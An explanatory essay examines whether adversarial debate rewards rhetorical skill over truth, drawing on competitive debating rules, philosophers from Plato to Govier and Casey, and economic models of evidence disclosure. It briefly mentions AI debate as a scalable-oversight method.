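# Does Debate Find the Truth? The Case That Adversarial Debate Rewards Rhetorical Skill over Careful Consideration

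## Debate formats and the charges made against them

In a debate, opposing sides argue before a judge or an audience, and each tries to win. Schools and universities run debates as competitions, broadcasters stage them as shows, and courts in many countries decide cases after hearing two opposed parties. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers hope to use debate to check the answers of AI systems. People have long disagreed about whether debate helps to find the truth. Manin (2017), in *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle*, traces the view that it does back to Herodotus, whose Persian counsellor Artabanus warns that nobody can choose the best opinion unless someone has voiced the contrary ones. The logician Willard Van Orman Quine thought that school debate sets "the goal of persuasion above the goal of truth". The philosopher Jonathan Ellis and the law student Francesca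 Hovagimian took up Quine's complaint in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Are school debate competitions bad for our political discourse?* (2019), a column that first ran in the New York Times.

Deliberation is an exchange in which the participants compare alternatives in order to reach a conclusion together. The political theorist Simone Chambers, in a definition that Politika quotes, requires participants who are "willing to revise preferences in light of discussion". Debate has no such requirement. In the assembly debates that Thucydides reports, as Manin points out, the orators make no attempt to persuade each other. They speak to the assembly, and the assembly votes. (Manin counts the whole procedure as deliberation by the assembly, so what he defends under the name of adversarial deliberation is debate.)

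Debate and deliberation can sound alike. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton (2012), in *Distinctive Features of Persuasion and Deliberation Dialogues*, concede that the difference is not always obvious at first sight, and look for it partly in the participants' aims. A committee member who objects that a plan costs too much may be debating or deliberating, depending on whether they have something to lose if the others show that the cost figure is wrong.

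### Four formats

Competitive debate is the most regulated format. The World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC) uses British Parliamentary debate, a four-team format. The organisers draw the sides and announce the topic 15 minutes before the start, and each speaker has seven minutes. WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) tells judges to rank the teams by how persuasive they were, judging as an imaginary "ordinary intelligent voter" with no specialist knowledge. Teams earn points for high ranks and need them to reach the knock-out rounds. In American policy debate, two teams of two debate a topic that lasts all year, with eight-minute speeches followed by five-minute ones, according to the NSDA, the national school debating association.

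In televised and online contests, speakers mostly choose their own sides and argue for views they hold. The viewers judge, usually without a formal vote. Speaking times range from a minute or two for an election candidate to an hour for a visiting lecturer, and some shows hardly limit them. In *Why Debate?*, Boyd (2026) uses the example of the YouTube channel Jubilee, where one person often faces 20 or more opponents. Winning brings votes, followers or a widely shared clip.

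A trial begins with an existing dispute, and each lawyer argues for their client. The judge or jury is not a party to the dispute. Manin stresses this difference from political debate, where citizens will have to live under the policy they are debating. The court decides how long each side may take, which can mean days of evidence, and its judgment binds the loser.

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides between them. Researchers usually assign the answers and limit the number or length of the turns. In the full version of the proposal, the winning system earns a reward in training. Debate is meant to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, a goal known as scalable oversight.

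A jury or the judge of an AI debate has to decide which side is right, while a tournament judge has to decide which side argued better. Television viewers can decide either and seldom say which. Tournaments do not record correct answers, since most topics have no agreed one. A list of tournament winners therefore does not measure accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer.

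### Five charges

Critics tend to conflate five complaints, any one of which could be true while the others are false.

1. *Fluency.* Fluent and confident speakers win whether or not they are right.
2. *Speed.* Short time limits favour claims that are quick to make and slow to refute.
3. *Scripts.* Prepared replies displace thought about what the opponent said.
4. *Concession.* Admitting that an opponent's point is right counts as losing, so nobody updates.
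5. *Self-persuasion.* Arguing for a side distorts the arguer's own beliefs.

The judge Alex Kozinski made the fluency charge against moot court, the mock appeals that law students argue. According to Dorf on Law's *Against Debate* (2012), moot court judges have to choose whoever did the better job and discount their own view of the law. A student can therefore fail to persuade the judges and still win, by doing better with a weak case than they expected. Kozinski wanted judges to vote mostly for the outcome they favoured, but the idea did not catch on. His objection is to the scoring, and it leaves open whether fluency would fool a judge whose task was to say who is right.

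Under WUDC's rules, a powerfully spoken sentence earns no credit unless it gives a reason for something. Under the same rules, however, judges should set aside their specialist knowledge and rely on the material presented, unless it patently contradicts common knowledge or is wildly implausible. So an economist on the panel who hears a plausible but false claim about inflation should let it stand until an opponent attacks it. A proper test of the charge that debate rewards fluency needs questions with known answers. The experimenter would vary the speakers' skill while keeping the answers fixed, and count how often the judge is wrong.

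A famous example of the speed charge is the "Gish gallop", a phrase Eugenie Scott coined in *Debates and the Globetrotters* (1994) for the style of the creationist Duane Gish. Scott directed the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American group that defends the teaching of evolution, and advised biologists who had accepted a challenge to debate. Suppose the creationist says in one sentence that even Stephen Jay Gould, a famous evolutionist, found no support for gradual evolution in the fossil record. The biologist must then explain that Gould was talking about the rate of evolution, not whether it happened, and that a famous name would not settle the matter anyway. Meanwhile, the creationist has made five more claims, and the audience will remember the ones the biologist didn't answer.

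Scientific American (2024) attributes the difficulty to the few minutes that biologists had to reply. That does not fully explain it, because by Scott's account the creationist spoke for 45 minutes or an hour in most of these debates. Longer speeches made things worse. The biologists were at a disadvantage because one side could make many claims without interruption, and Scott was quite willing to debate the same opponents on radio, where she could stop them after each claim. A more accurate charge is that the format allows too many claims per minute of reply. Scott also mentions that the audience often arrived in church buses to cheer for the creationist, so the format does not fully account for the result.

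In a training video that NCSE reviewed, Gish told future debaters to rehearse their presentation and bring a good set of notes, which would be especially helpful in the rebuttal, when a speaker answers what the opponent has just said. The founder of Public Forum, an American school format, hoped that any reasonably informed member of the public could judge it, but America Magazine complains that speed and "mountains of evidence" have grown there while the emphasis on logic has waned.

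This charge is stronger against some formats than others. A policy debater has a year to write answers on a single topic, while a British Parliamentary debater has 15 minutes to prepare, with no coach and no internet. Preparation can also help, since a reply researched for months may well be better than one made up on the spot. It does harm when the prepared reply misses what the opponent said, which anyone can check in a transcript.

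Boyd argues that the wish to win makes people obstinate, and that something is wrong with an exercise in which changing one's mind on good evidence amounts to defeat. Ellis and Hovagimian add that student debaters learn to listen for points to attack. Tournament rules also discourage concession. WUDC treats inconsistency between speakers on the same side as a fault, and judges may disregard both of two arguments that conflict, so a speaker who concedes a point that a partner relied on can hurt them both. But what debaters admit aloud can differ from what they believe privately, just as a lawyer who concedes nothing in court may know that the client is guilty.

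The last charge is that debate causes self-persuasion, meaning that debaters come to believe a position because they have had to argue for it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, looked for this at four British Parliamentary tournaments. The tournaments assign sides at random, so the two sides should start with the same views on average, and a systematic gap that appears afterwards comes from the assignment. Before anyone spoke, debaters already thought that factual statements convenient for their side were more likely to be true, and they were more confident in their side's case. An hour of argument did not close the gap, although debaters could by then list more arguments for the other side than before. The effect was only about a fifth as large as in laboratory studies. The charge therefore has decent evidence behind it for debaters, but this evidence does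 not cover judges, who argue for neither side.

### The case for debate

Defenders of debate argue that groups tend to overlook drawbacks when nobody has the job of disagreeing. Manin imagines an assembly discussing whether to give the police more powers. Its members differ in class, schooling and beliefs but share a fear of some danger. Each member finds another reason in favour, and the drawbacks hardly come up, although everyone is free to mention them, because people want to be liked and adjust what they say to suit the group. An opponent who wants to win, however, gains by finding a false statistic or bad inference and loses by letting it pass. On this view, debaters don't have to be fair-minded as long as both sides are motivated to win.

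When debaters are assigned sides instead of choosing them, a debate can include views that nobody in the room holds. John Stuart Mill admired the Catholic Church for listening to a "devil's advocate" before it declared anyone a saint. Manin thinks Mill missed the important part, which is that the Church for a long time required a devil's advocate and so heard objections that no individual would have volunteered. Similarly, when someone in Athens in the fourth century BC proposed to replace a law, the city elected five citizens to defend the old one.

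Listeners can also compare two opposing cases on one question more easily than many overlapping proposals. Manin's example is economic policy after a slump. The possible measures are many and interconnected, but ordinary citizens can understand a choice between cutting the deficit now and maintaining it until growth returns. He admits that this simplification is reductive and considers it a merit. This argument may be the weakest part of the defence. If the best policy is a mixture of the two, neither side has a reason to propose it, and the judge can only choose between two inferior policies.

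Manin defends debate for its value to the people who listen and then decide. His argument can hold even if debaters never concede and end up believing their own speeches, as long as the other side is there to answer them. The charge about speed is a stronger objection, because wanting to expose an error helps little if a debater has no time to do it.

### Three questions and a baseline

Debate might inform the judge, inform the debaters, or train good thinkers, and each claim needs separate evidence. The test of whether it informs the judge is the judge's accuracy, not a feeling of having learned something. Yglesias (2025), in *The case against debate*, suspects that debate as entertainment leaves viewers thinking they have learned more than they have. Testing whether debate informs the debaters requires comparing their beliefs before and after. A trial might inform the jury very well and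 leave both lawyers as partisan as they began, and few people would consider that a flaw in trials.

Debate's value as training is the hardest to settle, because the effect should show up years later and outside debates. Steiner and Panetta (2021), replying to Ellis and Hovagimian, hold that policy debate prepares students to contribute to public life. A former debater writing in Education Week (2017) credits the research done for debates with building a solid understanding of both sides and respect for contrary views, and Ellis and Hovagimian concede that preparing both sides can have this effect. In *Speculations on improving debating*, another former debater reports knowing more facts and spotting more fallacies, but worries that debaters also become very good at rebutting sensible arguments. Such testimony cannot separate the effects of debate from the traits of people who choose to take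 part.

Each of these questions also needs a baseline against which to compare debate. Suppose a judge answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 50 right alone, 60 after a debate on each, and 65 after a deliberation on each. A defender of debate can accurately report a gain of ten over judging alone, while a critic can report a loss of five compared with deliberation. In this case, a town council that would otherwise vote without discussion should hold a debate, unless it has the time and people for a deliberation.

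The writers compare debate with different baselines. Ellis and Hovagimian compare school debate with the Ethics Bowl, where each team defends whatever conclusion it reached through its own deliberation. Scott mostly compares debating a creationist with declining to debate. Manin compares debate with discussion among people who drift into agreement, and he cites experiments in which groups talked mainly about what every member already knew. He might put deliberation at 55 in the example, below debate. Experiments on AI debate often use consultancy as the baseline, in which a single advocate argues for one answer and the judge may question the advocate.

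Even with the baseline fixed, the total of 60 doesn't show whether speaking skill affected the verdicts. Suppose the better speaker has the correct side in 50 of the 100 debates. If the judge is right in 30 of those and 30 of the others, speaking skill makes no difference. If the judge is right in 45 of the debates where the better speaker is correct and only 15 of the others, the total is still 60 and debate still beats the judge's unaided guess, but the judge has sided with the better speaker in 80 of the 100 debates.

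## Philosophical arguments for and against adversarial argument

Plato gave the classic description of judges who side with the better speaker. In the *Gorgias*, the orator of that name boasts that he has often persuaded patients to accept treatment when their own doctors could not. Let an orator and a doctor go to any city, he adds, and compete before the assembly for the post of physician, and the assembly will choose the orator. Socrates makes him admit that this works only on people who know no medicine. Their exchange contains an argument against debate:

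1. People who know no medicine cannot tell a sound medical claim from one that merely sounds right.
2. They will therefore choose the speaker who sounds right.
3. A person can learn to sound right without learning medicine.
4. So a debate before such people is not a reliable way to find the doctor.

The second premise is open to doubt because it leaves out the doctor's reply. He can ask his rival which patients he has cured, and an assembly ignorant of medicine may still notice when a man dodges a question. The argument therefore depends on whether an opponent's questions can turn a technical matter into one that laypeople can judge, and Plato gives the doctor no chance to try. Rhetoric also doesn't always work against the truth. Gorgias's patients presumably did well to listen to him, since he was arguing for what the doctor had prescribed. Later in the dialogue, Socrates imagines a worse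 audience, a jury of children trying a doctor on charges brought by a pastry cook. The children not only lack medical knowledge but also prefer cake, and questioning the cook would not change that preference.

The *Euthydemus* gives an extreme example of contentious argument. Two brothers who used to teach fighting in armour now teach argument. One asks a boy whether the people who learn are the wise or the ignorant, while the other whispers to Socrates that they will refute the boy whichever he says. The boy first answers the wise, then switches to the ignorant, and they refute him both times. A method that defeats both answers to a question gives a listener no information about which is right. This suggests testing a debate format by having the teams swap sides. If the same team keeps winning, the results reflect its skill at debating rather than the merits of either position.

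Socrates refutes people too, but Moulton (2003), in *A Paradigm of Philosophy* (first published in 1983), thinks the common view of him as a more honest adversary is a misreading. His method, the elenchus, succeeds only if the other person comes to see the mistake, so it has to start from premises that person accepts. A debater can ignore what the opponent thinks and appeal to the audience. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates even considers being refuted a greater good than refuting someone else, since it is better to lose a false belief than to rid another person of one.

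### Aristotle on the strength of truth

Aristotle is more hopeful in the first chapter of the *Rhetoric*. He says that true and just things are by nature stronger than their opposites, so when a court decides wrongly, the speakers with the better case have themselves to blame. He offers this as a reason for honest people to study rhetoric. His premises are that people have a fair natural talent for recognising truth and that a true claim is usually easier to support. It follows that the true side will persuade, as long as both sides argue about equally well and the audience pays attention to the case.

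Aristotle knew that audiences often don't judge arguments on their merits. In the *Rhetoric*, he compares making a juror angry to bending a ruler before using it, and he approves of courts that forbid speakers to stray from the subject. In the third book, he attributes the power of good delivery to the defects of the listeners.

Aristotle and Plato can both be right, because truth can have an advantage and still lose. Suppose the true side starts with ten points in the judge's mind, and each speaker adds anywhere from 0 to 50 points for skill, with every value equally likely. The true side then wins 68 percent of the time. If everybody studies rhetoric, as Aristotle recommends, and the range of skill shrinks to 20 points, the true side wins about 88 percent of the time. But if the false side can always hire a speaker who is more than ten points better, the true side never wins, which fits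 Gorgias's claim that an orator would be chosen over a doctor for a medical post. Aristotle doesn't say how large truth's advantage is, and nobody could work it out by reasoning alone.

### Mill and the sincere opponent

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill calls it a pleasant falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution. He argues that because people are fallible, nobody has a right to be confident in an opinion until it has faced the best objections. People who hold the opinion tend to state those objections weakly, so they must hear them from someone who believes them and defends them in earnest. A theology student who has learned about atheism only from a bishop's lectures, for example, would still need to hear the case for it from an atheist.

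Read strictly, this supports open disagreement and counts against assigned sides, since a student who draws the atheist's side by lot doesn't believe it. But where an important truth has no sincere opponents, Mill accepts assigned sides as second best. He wants people to invent opponents and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could produce. He also regrets that modern education has nothing to replace Socratic dialogue and the disputations of medieval universities.

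How much worse assigned debaters are than sincere advocates depends on what belief adds. If it only adds effort, the chance of winning a trophy can do the same. But someone who has held an unpopular view for twenty years also knows which objections to it are shallow, and which textbook arguments for it no believer takes seriously. A debater can't learn that in 15 minutes of preparation. The self-persuasion that Schwardmann and colleagues found among tournament debaters may bring their conviction a little closer to a believer's, but it doesn't give them that knowledge.

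Mill's argument also doesn't require a winner, since people can hear both views without a clock, a score or a vote. But he does think a rough struggle between hostile camps is necessary, because on most practical questions each side holds part of the truth and few people are impartial enough to combine the parts. He admits that the struggle makes the partisans more sectarian, and thinks it benefits the calmer bystander who listens to both sides. Manin's defence of debate is similar, except that Mill's bystander has to take something from each side, which a judge who must name a winner can't do.

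### The adversary method

Moulton criticizes what she calls the Adversary Method, in which philosophers defend their claims against counterexamples and look for counterexamples to everyone else's. She acknowledges the case for it, which is that a claim that has survived the strongest available opposition is more likely to be correct than one that never faced it, and that adversarial examination is the most objective kind because anything gentler gives the claim an unfair advantage. She has little objection to the method as one procedure among many, but she objects to philosophers treating it as the standard for all good reasoning. Hundleby (2010), in *The Authority of the Fallacies Approach to Argument Evaluation*, found the same standard in popular textbooks on fallacies, where the goal of arguing is to defeat other arguments.

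Her best objection is that refuting an argument is different from settling a question. Her example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion, which she admires. Thomson grants her opponents that a fetus is a person. She asks readers to imagine waking up connected to a talented violinist who will die unless he stays plugged into them for nine months, and expects them to agree that they may unplug him. If they may, needing someone else's body does not give a person a right to it.

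The reasoning works well against that opponent. But Moulton says a woman deciding whether to have an abortion has much else to weigh, such as what she owes her family and friends and what world the child would enter, and these considerations affect one another. No counterexample can cover all of that, because a case that shared every important feature would be the same problem.

This objection shows that debate is incomplete, which is a weaker charge than saying it misleads. Someone who has followed Thomson's exchange with her opponents has learned that one popular argument has a flaw. The objection also has less force when the question is narrow. A jury doesn't need a whole system of ideas to decide whether the defendant fired the gun.

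Moulton describes two further ways in which adversarial criticism can fail to test a theory. A theory that exists only as a sketch is hard to refute, since its author can put off every counterexample until someone has worked out the details. She thinks sense-data theories, once popular accounts of perception, probably went out of fashion without being disproved, because nobody worked out their details. And because an adversary attacks one claim at a time, supporters of a large theory can lose an argument, revise that claim and keep the rest of the theory. Judges can partly correct the first problem by marking speakers down for vagueness. The second is harder to correct, because a debate is usually too short to examine a whole theory.

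Aggressive argument may also affect who takes part. Rooney (2010), in *Philosophy, Adversarial Argumentation, and Embattled Reason*, quotes the philosopher Helen Beebee, who remembers that as a doctoral student she gave papers in terror of ending up "intellectually beaten to a pulp". Women then made up about 20 percent of academic philosophers in Britain and the United States, compared with nearly 40 percent of academic staff in most other humanities and social sciences. If fear keeps people with good objections away, listeners never hear those objections.

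The figures don't prove that adversarial argument is the cause. Rooney herself points out that women made up close to half of law school admissions in many places, even though lawyers argue for a living. Politeness can also keep people from hearing criticism of their work. According to *Adversarialism in Philosophy*, a defence of the discipline's habits, surgeons often complain about awful research talks but never tell the speaker.

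Some critics blame the vocabulary of argument, in which people attack positions, shoot down points and win. The philosopher Cohen (1995) held that the metaphor of argument as war divides arguers into winners and losers and reduces complex questions to black and white, so that cleverness tends to beat insight. (Manin counts much the same simplification as a merit.) Cohen wanted new metaphors that leave room for cooperation. It is far from obvious that new words would change how people behave, since chess players also attack and defend but usually stay on good terms.

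### Is all argument adversarial?

Another group of philosophers replies that nobody can remove adversariality, the degree to which arguers treat each other as opponents to be beaten, or at least not all of it. The logician Trudy Govier made the best-known attempt to show this in 1999. Govier (2021), in *Reflections on Minimal Adversariality*, restates the argument, in which X is any claim that someone argues for:

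1. I hold X.
2. So I think X is correct.
3. So I think not-X is incorrect.
4. So I think people who hold not-X are mistaken.
5. If I have to argue for X, I will be arguing against not-X.
6. On this matter, then, people who hold not-X are my opponents.

Govier herself put question marks against the last two steps. She called the result minimal adversariality and distinguished it from "ancillary" adversariality, which includes hostility, name-calling and dogmatism. She thought arguers could and should avoid the ancillary kind.

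Rooney rejects more of the argument than Govier doubted. She thinks step 4 already slides from thinking a belief mistaken to thinking the person wrong, which is a different judgment. Someone who supplies reasons against X is helping to find out whether X is true, so "opponent" is the wrong word for them. And if the arguer ends up abandoning X, people will say that he lost, even though he has exchanged a probably false belief for a probably true one and the winner has learned nothing.

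Socrates would have agreed with that last point, but it holds only if the winning argument was right. If an orator talks a patient out of taking an effective medicine, the patient loses the argument and goes without the treatment. Rooney assumes that the more persuasive case is probably the true one, but whether debate makes this so is the question in dispute. She is also thinking of arguers who persuade each other, whereas in a debate the judge can reject the loser's case without the loser believing the winner's. Moulton observes that people who lose in public can blame their own performance, and may hold their belief more strongly afterwards.

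Govier now accepts that her model is flawed. She could have questioned the earlier steps as well, and a person exploring how one might justify X need not hold X. She also withdraws her general advice to be polite, since people often hold women to stricter standards of politeness than men. She still holds that anyone who supports a claim denies incompatible claims and has to deal with objections. This is hard to dispute, but it is as true of a committee comparing two bus routes as of two barristers in court, so it gives no reason to prefer the barristers' approach.

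Casey (2020), in *Adversariality and Argumentation*, calls an interaction adversarial when each participant tries to impede or compel the other, however politely. People cannot directly choose what to believe. Someone offered an ice cream to believe that 5 + 4 = 11, for example, could not do it. So an arguer who presents convincing evidence changes the listener's mind whether or not the listener wants it changed, and the listener may lose money, friends or pride as a result. Casey concludes that all arguing is adversarial, even among people who agree. He adds that people can consent to it, just as a chess player agrees to a game in which they will lose pieces against their will.

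Casey's argument depends mostly on his definition of "adversarial", by which a teacher who shows a pupil the mistake in a sum is interacting adversarially with the pupil. He may use the word that way, but a property that debate and deliberation share cannot explain why one of them would find the truth more often.

He also draws a more useful distinction, between things that only one person can have and things that everyone can share. Two drivers who want the last parking space are rivals, whereas everybody can have the same true belief. A tournament or an election ties true belief to victory, which only one side can have.

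Such conflicts of interest are central for Catarina Dutilh Novaes, another philosopher, who counts two people as adversaries if they pursue interests that cannot both be satisfied. How adversarial an argument should be then depends largely on how far their interests already clash. Two mathematicians checking a proof want the same thing, so the one who finds a gap has done the other a favour. A landlord and a tenant arguing over the rent have opposing interests, and demanding that the tenant be cooperative may only hide the grievance. Scientists are in between, because they share the aim of knowledge but compete for jobs and grants. Their norm that peers should scrutinise every claim helps them take criticism as part of the job rather than as an insult.

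A debating tournament fits this account badly. The debaters' interests clash only because the organisers offer a prize, so the clash has to be justified by how it helps the listeners or educates the debaters.

In *Angelic Devil's Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality*, Stevens and Cohen (2020) argue that much of this dispute comes from using "adversariality" to mean four different things. They separate the four and ask which ones are necessary for argument. This is the same Cohen who criticized the war metaphor 25 years earlier.

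| Sense of "adversarial" | What it means | Does argument need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | The arguer mainly wants to win | No, though it is very common |
| Stance | The arguer takes a role set against someone else's, as a prosecutor does | Not by definition, but biased humans probably do |
| Function | Somebody raises objections and doubts | Humans do, if they are to argue well |
| Persuasive effect | Reasons change beliefs without the believer choosing it | Yes, by definition |

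They argue that people need opponents because people notice evidence for their own view more readily than evidence against it, recognise good objections more easily than they think of them, and reason harder when they expect an attack. But an opponent who badly wants to win will confuse or intimidate the other person whenever that works. Their ideal is therefore an "angelic devil's advocate", who attacks in earnest but wants the other person to get it right, much as a boxer's sparring partner does.

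Stevens and Cohen think good devil's advocates are rare. Some people who take the role get carried away by wanting to win. Others argue half-heartedly, which is worse than useless because everyone believes the case has survived a real test. The compulsory devil's advocate whom Manin admires runs this risk, unlike Mill's sincere opponent.

They also don't expect rules to make ordinary people selfless. Courts require lawyers to disclose evidence to the other side, and some lawyers comply by sending so much paper that the opposing client could never afford to have it read. Appeals for cooperation work no better on people who are attached to their views. This is a serious problem for any defence of debate that relies on two selfish advocates offsetting each other, because one side may be unable to offset an opponent with more money or fewer scruples. The experiments on people who argue to win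 address how much the wish to win damages reasoning.

### Obstinacy and false balance

Boyd's charge that debate makes people obstinate concerns those who argue, and Mill had already granted something close to it. Boyd also objects that debate creates false balance, which affects those who listen. In December 2025 the American broadcaster CBS announced a series of town hall debates on questions such as "Has feminism failed women?" Boyd argues, roughly, that a debate presents two positions as equally worthy of consideration, so it misleads its audience when one of them is not, such as the view that the earth is flat. By choosing the question, the organizers also tell viewers what matters, which Boyd considers a political act before anyone has spoken.

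The argument works only if viewers take an equal hearing as a sign of equal merit, and they don't have to. A criminal court hears both sides and still presumes that the defendant is innocent, and a broadcaster could tell viewers that nearly every scientist is on one side. But viewers may forget this after an hour of lively argument.

False balance does the most harm when people already have a reliable source to follow. Suppose that viewers who follow the experts are right on 98 percent of settled scientific questions, while viewers who go by a debate are right on 80 percent. Staging a debate then makes viewers worse off if they would otherwise have followed the experts. But 80 percent would be a large improvement on a question where they would otherwise be guessing between two answers. Boyd's objection is therefore a strong one when the debate is about the shape of the earth, but a weak one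 when it is about next year's budget.

Boyd prefers the kind of discussion philosophers have, in which people work together to find the best arguments rather than try to defeat each other. Beebee might disagree that philosophers' discussions are like this. Boyd admits that philosophers can argue badly, but he still compares discussion at its best with televised debate.

One online defender of debate, an admirer of the philosopher Karl Popper, argues that it has advantages over collaboration. He grants that much debate is poor but defends a better kind, in which people write to each other over several days, quote each other exactly and trace contradictions to their source. When two people contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and he thinks finding out which takes less goodwill and shared vocabulary than a full collaboration. He also points out that a public intellectual who is open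 to collaboration but not to debate can stay wrong for a whole career, because critics who know better never get an answer.

That is a good reason to accept challenges from strangers. But the debaters he describes speak mainly to each other and only secondarily to the audience, and ideally they share the goal of reaching a conclusion. Boyd would probably call that a discussion, so the two men may disagree more about terminology than about how people should argue.

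### What needs data

Whether argument is adversarial by nature depends on what "adversarial" means, and the answer would not help a school decide whether to start a debating club. Two other conceptual points are more useful. Refuting an argument does not refute its conclusion, and a format in which the same team wins from either side does not show which side is right. Both points hold for every format and need no experiment.

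The charge that skill beats truth and Aristotle's answer to it both need data, because both depend on how large an advantage truth has with a given audience. Researchers could test Mill's preference for sincere opponents by comparing how accurately judges decide the same question when believers argue it and when advocates with assigned sides do. To test for false balance, they could ask viewers what experts believe, before and after an evenly staged debate. Testing whether debate makes people obstinate requires a comparison with people who discussed the same question without trying to win, because people who never debate can be obstinate too.

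## Economic models of a judge who hears opposing advocates

Aristotle believed that the true side usually has the easier case to make. Economists have worked out when a judge can rely on a similar advantage even though neither side cares about the truth. In their models, advocates show or withhold evidence, and the judge responds to nothing else. Because charm and delivery play no part, the models can't be used to test the charge that fluent speakers win whether or not they are right, but they can be used to test the main defence of debate, that two selfish advocates will reveal evidence that one alone would hide.

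In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) study advocates who can withhold facts but cannot fake them. Suppose a roof leaks after a repair, and the homeowner wants the builder to pay. The damage is £0, £1,000, £2,000 or £3,000, all equally likely, and both sides have a surveyor's report that gives the figure. Either may show it to an arbitrator, who wants to award exactly that amount.

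If only the homeowner takes part, the outcome depends on how shrewd the arbitrator is. A naive arbitrator who sees no report awards the average, £1,500. The homeowner therefore hides any report of £0 or £1,000, and the award is wrong half the time. A shrewd arbitrator asks why the homeowner is silent. She would show a report of £3,000, so silence means £2,000 at most. But then she should show a £2,000 report too, or the arbitrator will assume she has a lower one. The same reasoning applies to £1,000, so silence can only mean £0, and a shrewd arbitrator doesn't need to hear from the builder.

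An arbitrator who never thinks about anyone's motives will still see every report if both the builder and the homeowner can present evidence. The builder will show any report of £0 or £1,000, because both are better for him than paying £1,500, and the homeowner will show the others. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition is that in every possible case, somebody must want the judge to know the truth. Adding a second advocate isn't enough if he wants the same outcome as the first. A roofer who hoped to earn the award money by redoing the job, for example, would hide the same reports as the homeowner.

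This result weakens the charge about concession as it applies to judges, because the arbitrator learns everything even though neither party admits anything. But the result requires that both sides have the same evidence and that nobody can forge it.

### Forged, missing and expensive evidence

If forging a report costs nothing, the homeowner always produces one supporting an award of £3,000, and the builder always produces one supporting £0. The arbitrator can award the midpoint, £1,500, as would someone who had heard neither side. Plato's assembly was in this position when it listened to an orator and a doctor, since it could not check what either said about medicine. The charge that debate rewards fluency is most plausible in such cases, because a judge who cannot check the evidence may go by how the speakers sound.

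Missing evidence causes a different problem. Suppose only the homeowner can get a report, and she manages to get one half the time. If she is silent, she may simply have no report. A shrewd arbitrator who works out the odds will award a silent homeowner about £1,170. A homeowner whose report shows no damage will hide it and collect that sum, and one with £3,000 of damage but no report will get the same amount, because the arbitrator cannot tell them apart.

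Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who investigates alone, the inquisitorial procedure, with one who hears both parties, the adversarial procedure. He shows that hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because the arbitrator can take advantage of unequal access to evidence by deciding who bears the burden of proof.

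Suppose an arbitrator must decide whether the builder caused the leak, and the odds are even. The homeowner can prove it 60 percent of the time if the builder is at fault, and the builder can prove his innocence 90 percent of the time if he isn't. An arbitrator who investigates alone finds the answer 75 percent of the time, the average of the two, and otherwise tosses a coin, so 12.5 percent of the rulings are wrong. An arbitrator who hears the parties can rule against the builder whenever neither side proves anything, since an innocent builder would probably have had proof. That ruling is wrong only when the builder is innocent but can't prove it, which happens 5 percent of the time.

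But the arbitrator has to know which party is better informed. Placing the burden of proof on the homeowner would raise the error rate to 20 percent, which is worse than investigating alone. If both parties could prove their case 75 percent of the time, the two procedures would do equally well in this example. In the 1996 working paper of the same title, Shin attributes the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that the more a party already knows, the more the arbitrator gains when that party learns more.

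Presenting evidence also costs money. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, find that this cost can make a second advocate harmful, even one who opposes the first. Suppose the homeowner has a mildly helpful document but would have to pay a lawyer to present it. If she is the only party, she pays, because the arbitrator would otherwise assume the worst. If the builder will also present evidence, she expects that evidence to move the arbitrator some way towards what she privately believes is true. Staying silent would then hurt her case less, so she saves the fee. The builder reasons the same way about her. The arbitrator has two sources instead of one but hears less from each, and can end up knowing less overall. Kartik and colleagues present this as qualifying Shin's case for adversarial procedure.

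The effect reverses if hiding evidence, rather than presenting it, costs money. In January 2015, for example, American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Under such penalties, each party discloses more when it expects the other to disclose more, and a second advocate always helps the judge. So the case for adversarial trials depends partly on rules that punish concealment and keep evidence cheap to present.

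A rich party can also keep looking until it finds extreme evidence. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, model an adversarial court that compares the most favourable evidence from each side and an inquisitorial court that averages all the evidence it collects. Suppose the true damage is £2,000, and each survey is wrong by up to £500 in either direction, with every error equally likely. If the homeowner commissions ten surveys and shows the highest, while the builder can afford only two and shows the lower, the midpoint of the two figures will be about £120 too high on average. If each side commissions two surveys, the bias disappears. Kobayashi and Froeb find that neither procedure is always better, because the parties know more than a neutral court but the court is unbiased.

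### Paying people to look

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that two partisans will search for evidence more thoroughly than one neutral investigator. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, had already used the idea to explain why governments have separate ministries for industry and the environment, neither of which is supposed to pursue the general good. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate and extend the model.

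A hypothetical city can expand its tram network, cut it or leave it alone. There may be strong evidence for expanding and strong evidence for cutting. If both kinds are found, or neither is, the city should leave the network alone. Looking for either kind takes £100 worth of effort and succeeds half the time. The city can't observe effort or write a contract about the quality of evidence, so it has to base pay on the decision.

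Suppose it hires one investigator and offers a bonus if the network changes. An investigator who looks only for reasons to expand earns the bonus half the time. Looking for reasons to cut as well doubles the work, but the chance of a bonus remains one half, because a quarter of the time both searches succeed and the findings cancel out. The investigator therefore wouldn't do the second search. A bonus for leaving the network alone doesn't help, since the investigator could earn it without searching at all.

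Now suppose the city hires one advocate for expanding and another for cutting, and pays each £400 if the decision goes their way. An advocate who searches wins a quarter of the time, when their own search succeeds and the other advocate's fails, so their expected fee is £100, just enough to cover the effort. An advocate who doesn't search earns nothing. The city gets both searches done for an average of £200.

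This is a good argument for partisanship, but it compares advocates with an investigator who works only for the bonus. A transport researcher who wanted to know whether trams are worth the money would look for evidence on both sides without one. The argument also applies only to formats that leave time for research, so it fits trials and American policy debate much better than British Parliamentary debate, which allows 15 minutes of preparation. Where it does apply, self-persuasion is less of a problem for the judge, because the advocates' beliefs don't matter as long as they keep looking for evidence.

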